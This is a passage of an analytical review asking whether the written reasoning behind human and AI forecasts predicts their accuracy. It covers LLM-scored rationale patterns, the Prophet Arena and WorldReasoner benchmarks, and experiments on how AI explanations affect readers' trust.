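| Timing | Use of the time left before the question closes | Positive |
| Inside view | Attention to the current case only, with no precedents | Negative |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for one outcome and no search for evidence of others | Negative |
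| Causal reasoning | A clear cause that will influence the outcome | None |

For each forecast, GPT-4o received a single prompt with the question, its resolution criteria, the date, the forecaster's probability, the rationale and descriptions of all sixty patterns. It scored each pattern 0, 1 or 2. The researchers give the two-sentence rationale about the six-party talks as an example of an input. It mentions how little time is left, so it should score well for timing. Its pessimism fits a forecast of 2%, so it should also score well for agreement between forecast and rationale. But it cites no precedents, which should count against it as a sign of an inside view.

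The average rationale showed about 11 of the 60 patterns. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. The researchers dropped 10 patterns because they were so rare, which left 50.

They then combined the fifty scores with LASSO regression. An ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit past accuracy, but with fifty overlapping patterns and outcomes full of luck, many of those weights would be noise. LASSO adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises:

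average squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

A pattern gets a weight of exactly zero unless it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. A higher λ removes more patterns. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best predictions on data they had held back from the fitting.

They also kept each question's outcome from affecting the scores of its rationales. They divided the 368 ACE questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four, used them to score the rationales in the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every group.

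The composite score is the accuracy that the regression predicts. For single forecasts, an average rationale scores −0.045, slightly worse than the crowd. Nineteen patterns raise or lower that score. Each standard deviation of agreement between forecast and rationale adds 0.023, while each standard deviation of extreme confidence subtracts 0.019 and each standard deviation of confirmation bias subtracts 0.010. A separate regression for forecasters, based on scores averaged over each person's rationales, kept 20 patterns.

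### What the scores predict

The table shows how closely the composite scores correlated with accuracy. For the older methods, the researchers used the same approach to combine 122 text measures, including the comparison-class classifier and the complexity scores.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Older methods, main ACE sample | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| EQMs, main ACE sample | 0.19 | 0.51 |
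| EQMs, ACE sample with readers' ratings | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| EQMs, Team Dynamics study | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The researchers' preregistered test compared EQMs with the older methods in the main ACE sample, and EQMs did better at both levels. For the Team Dynamics study, they used the ACE weights without refitting them, although the people, questions and forecast format were all new. They changed only the wording of five descriptions, to suit quantiles.

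A correlation of 0.19 is still weak. By the same calculation as for readers' ratings, someone who always trusted the forecast with the higher score would choose the more accurate one about 56 times out of 100. Replacing LASSO with a more flexible method that allows patterns to interact raised the correlation only to 0.22.

The scores seem to contain information about the particular forecast, not only its author. When the researchers fitted the weights on one ACE season and tested them on the next, the score for a single rationale had a correlation of 0.16 with the accuracy of its forecast, slightly above the 0.13 for the author's past accuracy. The correlation was only 0.11 for a score based on all of the author's rationales that season. If a rationale reflected only its author's general skill, this broader score should have predicted accuracy at least as well, because averaging reduces noise.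 However, the two scores use different weights, so the comparison is not exact.

Of the fifty individual patterns, 80% correlated with single-forecast accuracy in the expected direction, though some of these correlations were close to zero. Among the 23 patterns with a clear correlation (p below .001), 21 went in the expected direction. One exception was that people who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly better forecasters than average.

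Team membership may explain some of the forecaster-level result in ACE. Forecasters in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone, and expressing agreement with a teammate had the third-largest positive weight, so it could raise the correlation simply by identifying who was in a team. But team membership can't explain most of the result, because the correlation was still 0.46 in the Team Dynamics study, where participants wrote their rationales before any contact with a team.

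### Finding the weak is easier than finding the best

The scores are most informative at the bottom of the scale. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts and forecasters into nine equal groups by composite score, as they did for readers' ratings. The table shows how much average accuracy rose from the lowest to the highest group within each third:

| | Lowest-scored third | Middle third | Highest-scored third |
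|---|---|---|---|
| ACE forecasts (Brier score differential) | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Team Dynamics forecasts (rank) | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| ACE forecasters (normalised score) | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Team Dynamics forecasters (rank) | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

In ACE, the lowest-scored ninth of forecasts had an average differential of −0.13. If the crowd gave an event a 20% chance and it did not happen, a forecast of about 41% would have that differential. The third-lowest ninth averaged −0.04, equivalent to a forecast of about 28% in the same example. Above that group, forecasts improved only slightly as scores rose.

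The Brier score differential could produce some of this pattern, because a forecast can lose to the crowd by far more than it can usually beat it. But the same pattern appeared in the Team Dynamics ranks, which don't have this imbalance, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

The most heavily weighted marker, agreement between a rationale and its forecast, may be another cause. Nearly all ACE rationales showed at least some agreement, so this marker can identify the few that didn't but can hardly distinguish among the rest. More generally, readers can often spot a contradiction or a wild guess in the text, but two careful forecasters who settle on 10% and 20% may write equally sensible paragraphs.

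This asymmetry makes the scores less useful for improving a group forecast. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty with the highest scores, and compared the selected group's accuracy with that of all thirty. Selecting by the scores of single forecasts improved accuracy little, especially when they used the group's median.

An invented example shows why. Suppose ten people give 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 70% and 90%, and the event does not happen. A perfect screening tool removes the last two. These are the group forecasts, with their Brier scores in brackets:

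| | All ten forecasts | Without the two worst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.5% (0.060) | 10.6% (0.011) |
| Median | 11% (0.012) | 10% (0.010) |

Removing the bad forecasts greatly improves the mean but barely changes the median, because they had little effect on the median to begin with. Improving the median much further would require a score that can identify the best of the sensible forecasts.

Selecting forecasters worked better than selecting individual forecasts, and the clearest gains came from keeping forecasters with good past accuracy or a high forecaster-level EQM score. However, the researchers calculated each forecaster's EQM score from rationales written over the whole season, including those written after the forecast in question. Someone using the method live would have fewer rationales early in a season, so the score would probably be less reliable.

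### Do the scores really beat readers?

The composite outperformed ACE readers on single forecasts, 0.23 against 0.07, but the comparison favored the composite because its weights were fitted to earlier forecasts and the model's input included the forecaster's probability.

The probability matters because the marker with the most weight, agreement between forecast and rationale, depends on it. This marker and its opposite, disagreement, together carry about a quarter of the total weight in the composite at both levels. Suppose a rationale explains why an event is very unlikely, but the forecaster enters 40%. If the crowd forecast is 5% and the event does not happen, the differential is −0.16, a bad result. GPT-4o could detect that the number doesn't fit the reasons, but an ACE reader saw only a sensible argument and could not tell that anything was wrong.

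GPT-4o's input included the forecast probability for all sixty scores, so the probability could have affected other markers too. For example, a forecast of 99% might have made the same words look more like extreme confidence. The older methods analysed only the rationale's wording, so some of the EQMs' advantage over them might also come from the probability.

Karvetski and colleagues mention that ACE readers did not see the probabilities, but their robustness checks do not show how much this mattered. All six variations of the prompt they tried, such as shuffling the patterns or asking for scores in words instead of digits, kept the probability. Rescoring the 5,190 rated rationales without it would cost under $40 at the price they report. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the ACE result how much readers missed in the text and how much they missed because they never saw the probability.

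GPT-4o may also have learned many of the outcomes in training, which would give it an advantage over the readers. The ACE questions resolved between 2011 and 2015, and the model's training data run to October 2023, whereas the readers rated their tips before the events were decided. The prompt did not ask GPT-4o who was right, but a model trained on news that the six-party talks never resumed might be quicker to label an optimistic rationale as oversimplified or biased.

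The Team Dynamics questions resolved in summer 2025, so GPT-4o could not have learned their outcomes in training. The composite still correlated at 0.16 with single-forecast accuracy, which shows that it doesn't depend on memory alone. Memory may have inflated the ACE figures, but the lower correlation here could also come from the different form of the forecasts or from using weights fitted to another tournament.

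Readers did slightly better than the composite on these newer forecasts, with a correlation of 0.19. The composite was still better at identifying good forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33. The claim that EQMs beat readers is reasonably well supported for forecasters, but for single forecasts it depends on ACE, where the model had access to the probability and possibly the outcomes.

Readers can also miss something even when their ratings are the better predictor, because ratings and EQM scores may pick up different signs. The published correlations make it possible to estimate how well the two would predict accuracy together. If a and b are their correlations with accuracy and c is their correlation with each other, the best weighted combination has a correlation of:

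√((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

| | Readers' ratings | EQM composite | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Team Dynamics forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| ACE forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Team Dynamics forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

For the Team Dynamics forecasts, adding the composite to the ratings raises the correlation with accuracy from 0.19 to 0.22, and the share of variation explained from about 3.6% to 4.9%. So the model picked up signs of accuracy that those readers missed, although some may again have come from the quantiles in its prompt. The readers also noticed things that the markers don't cover. The combined figures are slightly too high, because the formula uses the weights that best fit the same data.

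### How stable are the scores?

Karvetski and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score all 55,463 rationales. The average kappa between the two models was 0.59, compared with 0.24 between pairs of ACE readers. The models' task was easier, since they scored defined patterns while the readers judged overall usefulness. On some patterns the models agreed only slightly, with a kappa below 0.20. Their scores may also match because both models make the same mistakes, since they were probably trained on much of the same text. Gemini's scores predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly less well than GPT-4o's (0.15) and the accuracy of forecasters slightly better (0.54).

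Small changes to the prompt made little difference. In the five variations that kept the three-point scale, 82% to 95% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. Scoring each pattern in a separate prompt changed far more scores. In a random sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model.

Some of the separate scores were useless. When GPT-4o scored only whether the forecast and rationale disagreed, it gave 497 of the 500 the top score for disagreement. It also reported a clear error in turning the rationale into a forecast in 473 of them, although this pattern had been so rare in the joint scoring that the researchers dropped it. They suggest that seeing related patterns side by side helps the model tell them apart.

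A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning outside the full list of sixty. If someone asked GPT-4o only about the most heavily weighted idea, whether a forecast contradicts its rationale, it would answer yes for almost every forecast. Two models may agree well when scoring the full list, but that doesn't show that either has measured a stable property of the text.

Even a stable score wouldn't show that the patterns improve forecasts, because the evidence is correlational. Forecasters who know a subject well may both write more concretely and forecast better. If so, teaching other people to write concretely would not improve their forecasts. Someone who stops writing that an event "will" happen may get a better score for confidence while still entering a forecast of 97%. The ACE training experiment came closer to testing cause and effect, and its training changed how people wrote without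 measurably improving their forecasts.

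## When an AI forecasts, does better-looking reasoning go with better accuracy?

Models that get higher scores for their reasoning tend to forecast better, but there is little evidence that a given model's forecasts are more accurate when its rationales look better. In the Prophet Arena benchmark, average reasoning scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.87 across 11 models. In WorldReasoner, which also compares individual forecasts, the reasoning behind correct forecasts covered only slightly more of the important events than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Language models and formulas did most of the grading in both benchmarks, so neither shows how well people could judge a forecast's accuracy from its rationale.

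### How accurate AI forecasters are

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena and used it to compare language models with the prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. The study scored 23 models, counting different settings of one model separately, on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. About three-quarters of the events were in sports.

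The best models were about as accurate as the market. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had an average Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market, a difference well within the margin of error. Its lead was larger on 152 events of which only a quarter were from sports (0.128 against 0.149).

Each model saw current market prices and summaries of recent news before it forecast, so it could have matched the market by copying it. These results therefore don't show that the models could match human forecasters on their own. Several models beat the market when an event was still far off, but in the last hours before resolution the market reacted faster to news and became more accurate than they were.

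The researchers also simulated betting $1 on each contract. They bought "yes" if a model's probability was above the market price and "no" if it was below. No model broke even, and the best one, Claude Opus 4.1, got back 98 cents per dollar bet. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### How Prophet Arena grades reasoning

For a sample of events, Yang and colleagues asked the models to set out their reasoning in more detail. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then graded it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

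| Dimension | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|
| Sources | Every fact comes from a direct, reliable source |
| Evidence | The reasoning includes all the critical evidence and ranks it by importance |
| Synthesis | Each step is explicit, with a justified numerical weight for each piece of evidence |
| Alignment with the forecast | Every probability follows mathematically from the evidence and weights |
| Uncertainty | The reasoning explores several specific uncertainties and quantifies their effects |

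This rubric rewards thorough and transparent analysis, which may still lead to a bad forecast. A model could cite official statistics, give each one a numerical weight and correctly calculate a probability from them, but still be far off because one weight was wrong.

Conversely, a forecaster who copied the market price and wrote only "The market price is 74%, so my forecast is 74%" would probably get low marks for evidence, synthesis and uncertainty. Yet copying the market gives a Brier score of 0.187, which only GPT-5 equalled or beat.

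To check the judge, people graded 170 pieces of reasoning with the same rubric. They didn't know which model had written each one or how the judge had scored it. On average, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.42 points, and over 94% were within one point.

These figures don't show how much better than chance the agreement was. If a person and a judge each gave a 4 to 70% of rationales and a 3 to the rest, at random, their scores would differ by 0.42 points on average and never by more than one point. The models' averages for synthesis ranged from 2.29 to 4.14, so the real scores were probably more spread out than that, and the agreement was probably better than chance. A correlation or a kappa would have shown by how much.

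Even perfect agreement would show only that people and the judge apply the rubric in the same way, not that their scores predict accuracy.

### Comparing models in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues publish reasoning scores for 11 models, along with their Brier scores and betting returns, but they don't calculate how closely these are related. The table lists the models by their average reasoning score:

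| Model | Reasoning score | Brier score | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 3.88 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 | $0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 | $0.88 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 3.73 | 0.187 | $0.89 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.61 | 0.188 | $0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 | $0.90 |
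| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 | $0.97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | $0.81 |

The correlation between reasoning score and accuracy is 0.87, with the Brier score reversed so that higher means better. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.97. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but three are the same model at different settings. The reasoning scores also come from a smaller sample of events than the Brier scores.

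Much of the correlation comes from the three models at the bottom of the table. Among the other eight, it falls to 0.61, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.92, so the reasoning scores may not help much in choosing between good models. For example, the judge rated Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning 0.78 points higher than GPT-4o's, but their Brier scores were almost the same.

Reasoning scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with betting returns, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.72. GPT-4o had the second-lowest reasoning score and the highest return in the table. This is partly because a few large wins can greatly change an average return. Returns also measure something different from accuracy, as an example adapted from the paper shows.

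Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and the market price is 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%. A is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score (0.26 against 0.33). But A's forecast is below the market price, so A bets on "no" and on average gets back 80 cents per dollar. B bets on "yes" and on average gets back $1.20 per dollar, despite being badly overconfident.

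### Why better models may write better reasoning

The correlation of 0.87 is much higher than the 0.40 and 0.33 that Karvetski and colleagues found between human forecasters' ratings and accuracy. One reason is that each model's Brier score averages over far more events than most people forecast, so luck affects it less. The models also range from fairly weak to among the best of their time. A more capable model is likely to both forecast and explain itself better, even if its explanations don't affect its forecasts.

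As GPT-5's reasoning effort setting increased, its reasoning score rose from 3.61 to 3.73 to 3.88, and its Brier score improved from 0.188 to 0.187 to 0.184. However, the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

Across the 11 models, all five dimensions of reasoning correlate with accuracy about equally, at between 0.81 and 0.85. Yang and colleagues argue that synthesis and alignment account for most of the difference in performance between models because scores vary more on these two dimensions, but a wider spread doesn't make a dimension a better predictor. Among the eight models with the highest reasoning scores, synthesis stands out with a correlation of 0.78, while alignment has only 0.33. Eight models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from either figure.

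An experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether fuller reasoning improves forecasts. Twelve models made forecasts under both the normal prompt, which asks for a three-sentence rationale, and the prompt for more detailed reasoning. Six did slightly better with the detailed prompt and six slightly worse, and the average change in Brier score was less than 0.001. Yang and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt mainly produced a structured summary and didn't improve the prediction. A reader could easily prefer the longer rationale even though the forecast was no better.

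### Comparing single forecasts in Prophet Arena

Comparing models, like comparing human forecasters, can't show which of a single model's forecasts to trust. Yang and colleagues don't report whether a model's best-explained forecasts were also its most accurate.

One of their examples shows how hard this could be to judge. Before a Club World Cup match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same news and market prices. GPT-4o gave a draw a somewhat higher chance than the market did, because Madrid had a new coach and an uncertain line-up. Gemini mentioned the same problems but decided that Al Hilal's injured top scorer and the gap in quality between the teams outweighed them. The match ended 1–1:

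| | Madrid win | Draw | Al Hilal win | Brier score after the draw | Brier score if Madrid had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 13% | 8% | 0.46 | 0.02 |

(The benchmark averages the Brier scores of the three possible results.)

Both rationales are sensible and use much the same evidence. They differ in how much weight they give to Madrid's problems, and a reader without knowledge of football would struggle to say which was right. The result favours GPT-4o, but one match is little evidence of whose weighting was better.

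### How WorldReasoner checks reasoning against events

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, checked whether a forecast's reasoning included the events that later proved important. Their benchmark has 345 questions whose outcomes are already known. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as search, receives a question and a simulated date before the question resolved. It can search only articles published before that date.

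The agent gives an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings it also draws a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which events cause, enable or prevent others.

A second set of agents, which know the outcome, builds a reference graph for each question. These agents estimate how strongly each event affected the outcome and how confident they are in that estimate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of the two numbers is the event's impact score, and the five events with the highest scores are the key events. The benchmark then measures:

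- key-event recall = key events in the forecast's graph / all key events
- source precision = the forecast's sources that are also in the reference evidence / all of the forecast's sources

One of the benchmark's questions is whether ChatGPT will reach a billion users. Suppose an agent answering it uses eight articles, five of which are also in the reference evidence, and its graph includes one of the five key events. Its source precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its key-event recall is 1/5, or 20%. An event counts as a match only if the agent's description is similar enough to the reference description and the dates are no more than seven days apart.

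Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, usually with a simulated date halfway through the forecasting period. For each model, they excluded questions that opened before its training data ended, which left 525 forecasts in each setting.

Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all 120 questions correctly, but only 52.7% of the 55 that remained after the exclusions. Some of its correct answers to the excluded questions may have come from memory. A model that has memorized an outcome can write a plausible argument for it, and a reader couldn't tell that the argument wasn't the reason for the forecast.

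### Causal graphs did not improve accuracy

Search helped the agents, but drawing a causal graph did not. The table shows the averages for four of the settings:

| Setting | Correct answers | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither search nor graph | 58.7% | – | – |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 4.9% | – |
| Search only | 68.8% | – | 62.9% |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |

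Among agents with search, drawing a graph brought no visible gain in accuracy. Agents that drew one got 23 fewer of the 525 questions right than those that didn't, and all six models had fewer correct answers and slightly worse Brier scores with a graph. But the models answered many of the same questions, so these aren't six independent results, and the difference could be chance.

Chi and colleagues conclude that drawing graphs helps agents recover key events. Their results don't test this directly, because an agent without a graph has no key-event recall to compare. The increase from 4.9% to 9.8% occurred when agents that were already drawing graphs could also search.

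The researchers suggest that agents can find relevant events but have trouble weighing them and turning them into a probability. In their example, GPT-4o had search, a graph and a simulated date one day before resolution. It recovered nearly as many key events as Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% against 13.3%) but answered only 66.9% of its questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 79.6%.

### Correct and incorrect forecasts compared

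To see whether better-grounded reasoning went with correct answers, Chi and colleagues split the forecasts in each setting by whether they were right:

| Setting | Forecasts | Number | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | Correct | 297 | 5.1% | – |
| | Incorrect | 228 | 4.7% | – |
| Search only | Correct | 361 | – | 63.7% |
| | Incorrect | 164 | – | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | Correct | 338 | 10.8% | 62.6% |
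| | Incorrect | 187 | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The gap in key-event recall between correct and incorrect forecasts is tiny without search and small with it. With search and a graph, correct forecasts recovered an average of 0.54 key events out of five and incorrect ones 0.40, a difference of about one event for every seven forecasts.

A rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.10 between recall of key events and a correct answer, assuming that agents recover each event independently. The actual correlation is probably lower, because an agent that finds one event is likely to find related ones, which makes recall vary more between forecasts. Readers' ratings of human rationales had correlations of 0.07 and 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, so the link here appears similarly weak, although the measures differ.

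Source precision was more strongly correlated with correct answers when agents both searched and drew a graph. The published averages imply that this correlation was at least 0.14. When agents only searched, correct and incorrect forecasts had almost the same source precision.

The scoring rule may explain part of this contrast. A forecast with no sources gets a source precision of zero, so any runs in which an agent found or cited nothing would lower the average. If those runs also tended to end in wrong answers, they would widen the gap even if the choice of sources made no difference in the other runs.

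Chi and colleagues also split the results by model, which comes closest to showing whether one model's better-grounded forecasts are its more accurate ones. These are the results with search and a graph:

| Model | Correct / incorrect forecasts | Gap in key-event recall (percentage points) | Gap in source precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79 / 29 | +2.6 | +29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65 / 53 | +2.4 | +19.8 |
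| GPT-5.4 | 32 / 23 | +1.1 | +13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 / 38 | +2.4 | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 / 23 | +1.6 | +7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 / 21 | +3.9 | −3.6 |

Correct forecasts had higher recall for every model, so differences between models can't fully explain the overall gap. The gap in source precision ranged from large to slightly negative across models. Chi and colleagues warn that these groups are small and describe the comparison as exploratory, not a ranking of the models.

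A model's correct and incorrect forecasts also concern different questions. Some questions may be both easier to answer and easier to research, perhaps because the press covers them closely. The model would then tend to have better sources when it was right, even if the sources weren't why it was right.

### Judging reasoning in hindsight

WorldReasoner can't show what a reader could have noticed at the time, because it builds its reference graphs after the outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and an agent lists good reasons to doubt it and forecasts 30%. If the event happens, the reference graph is meant to explain why, so it will probably give more weight to developments that made the event more likely than to the agent's doubts. The agent then scores badly for both reasoning and accuracy, even though 30% was the correct probability.

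Like outcome bias in human readers, this would make reasoning scores and accuracy look more closely related than they are, so the small gap in recall may overstate how much better the reasoning behind correct forecasts was.

Hindsight also makes the test very hard, because some of the key events may happen after the simulated date. An agent can recover those only by predicting them and getting the date right to within a week. Moving the simulated date to one day before resolution raised average recall from 9.8% to 14.4%. Low recall may therefore reflect the limits of what anyone could have known, as well as poor reasoning.

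The reference graphs contain errors too. Paid reviewers checked 492 events from the graphs and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and left 8.7% unresolved. If key events have similar errors, some agents lost marks for omitting events that never happened.

As another check, Chi and colleagues compared the graphs with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The overall direction of the events in a graph matched the overall movement of the price for 75.3% of 81 questions. Two things weaken this evidence: the price moves towards the outcome as a question resolves, and the agents that built the graph already knew the outcome. Single events matched price movements around the same time in 59.7% of 278 cases.

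### Reasoning scores for numerical forecasts

Two other benchmarks grade reasoning about time series, such as hourly traffic or daily share prices. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the reasoning behind numerical forecasts on four dimensions. It measured the forecasts' error relative to a simple method that repeats the last cycle in the data. Models with higher reasoning scores had smaller errors, and the researchers conclude that reasoning quality is a reliable driver of accuracy.

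The benchmark's design makes some correlation likely. One of the four dimensions is "forecasting correctness", so the scores don't measure reasoning alone. The judge also compares each model's reasoning with a reference text, and the researchers kept a reference text only if a forecast based on it beat the simple method. A model whose reasoning resembles the reference is therefore following an argument the researchers selected because it led to a better forecast. As in Prophet Arena, more capable models may also be better at both reasoning and forecasting.

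Individual results are less consistent. When Ahamed and colleagues had models predict future events as part of their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error on electricity data fell from 2.85 to 1.33, and its average judge score rose from 2.8 to 3.6. On road traffic, the same change reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's error from 1.43 to 1.29, but its judge score fell from 3.2 to 2.8.

Reasoning sometimes made forecasts worse. In one case, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error on Amazon's share price from 0.72 to 1.11. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias", where a model invents a causal story for movements that are mostly random. The judge gave three models between 3.2 and 4.0 out of 5 for consistency between their logic and their numbers when reasoning about this share price, but a forecast can be consistent with a story that is wrong.

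*TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a language model writes out its reasoning and a separate forecasting model uses it to produce the numbers. The reasoning affected the forecasts, which moved in the expected direction 97% of the time when the researchers edited the text to say that an event would have a larger effect. Training the system with written reasoning reduced its average forecast error by about 6%.

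These results show that reasoning can be useful, but not that readers could use it to pick out the best forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did compare judge scores with correctness, on questions about existing data, such as how many events a series contains. The judge rated how well the reasoning supported the model's own answer. Correct answers averaged 4.90 out of 5 and wrong answers 4.43, so even wrong answers usually came with reasoning that appeared to support them.

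### The missing test with human readers

Karvetski and colleagues compared accuracy with ratings that people gave human rationales before the outcome. None of these four benchmarks does the same for AI rationales. Automatic scores can't replace people's ratings, which may predict accuracy better or worse than the scores do.

Prophet Arena's check of its judge came closest to testing this, because people graded 170 pieces of AI reasoning about events with known outcomes. But Yang and colleagues compared these grades only with the judge's scores, not with the forecasts' accuracy. They also don't say whether the graders knew the outcomes, so outcome bias could have affected the grades.

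Even if the graders didn't know, 170 forecasts would be too few to detect a weak link. If the grades had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.25. That range includes both no relationship and one stronger than either study of human rationales found for single forecasts.

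## How far can an AI's reasoning be judged on its face?

Reading an AI's reasoning helps people discard some bad answers, but it is a poor way to choose among answers that all look sensible. In experiments with known correct answers, explanations tended to make people more willing to accept a model's answers, and made them only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of these experiments used exam or quiz questions instead of forecasts, so they are indirect evidence about AI forecasters.

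### Do longer explanations help readers?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge language models by their explanations. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Few of them knew enough to work out the exam answers themselves.

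The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which the participants didn't see, gave 75% to 78%. So the probabilities contained a good deal of information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

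In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the single sentences. The wording of that sentence was more useful. When the researchers kept only the cases where "sure" or "not sure" matched the model's own probability, people's estimates became more accurate.

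Extra length doesn't always make people more trusting. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each invented applicant had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula decided who was a good hire. The AI was given only the education and experience ratings. In the second half, participants also saw personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants made a decision, read the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

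Participants' final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw one line of argument and 81.7% when they saw three. Seeing any reasoning made people more likely to follow a model they knew was missing the most important fact, and seeing three lines of argument instead of one made no real difference. Someone who reads an AI's forecast after hearing news the model hasn't seen is in much the same position.

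Seeing personality fit improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no AI reasoning, but by only 16.2 points when they read a brief version of the reasoning and 15.0 when they read a long one. This gap may come partly from the first half of the experiment, where the AI was the better judge and people who read its reasoning agreed with it more and benefited from doing so.

The two studies can be partly reconciled. Chen and colleagues' brief version contained a complete argument, whereas the shortest explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study contained none, so people may respond mainly to whether there is an argument. But Steyvers and colleagues also found that long explanations inspired more confidence than short ones that gave a reason, so length probably matters in some settings.

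### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who couldn't easily check the answers. Each participant, a high-school graduate, saw eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

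The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that R1 generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One group's explanations argued for the answer, and the other's argued both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
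|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 59% |

The figures from Palod and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations helped. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones. The two-sided explanations did reduce wrong acceptances, from 54% to 47%, but each percentage in the first two columns comes from only about 100 judgments. By a standard calculation, differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of explanation is best, but readers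 were far from reliable with all of them, since the most successful groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages make it possible to work out how often the answers were right in each case, and so how closely these ratings were related to accuracy:

| | Answers right when readers found the explanation helpful | Answers right when they did not | Correlation |
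|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 55% | 44% | 0.11 |
| Summary of the trace | 52% | 47% | 0.04 |
| Argument for the answer | 51% | 47% | 0.03 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 43% | 0.08 |

These correlations are about as weak as those between readers' ratings and the accuracy of single human forecasts, which were 0.07 and 0.19. None is clearly different from zero, since each is based on only about 200 judgments. Participants rated the explanations after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

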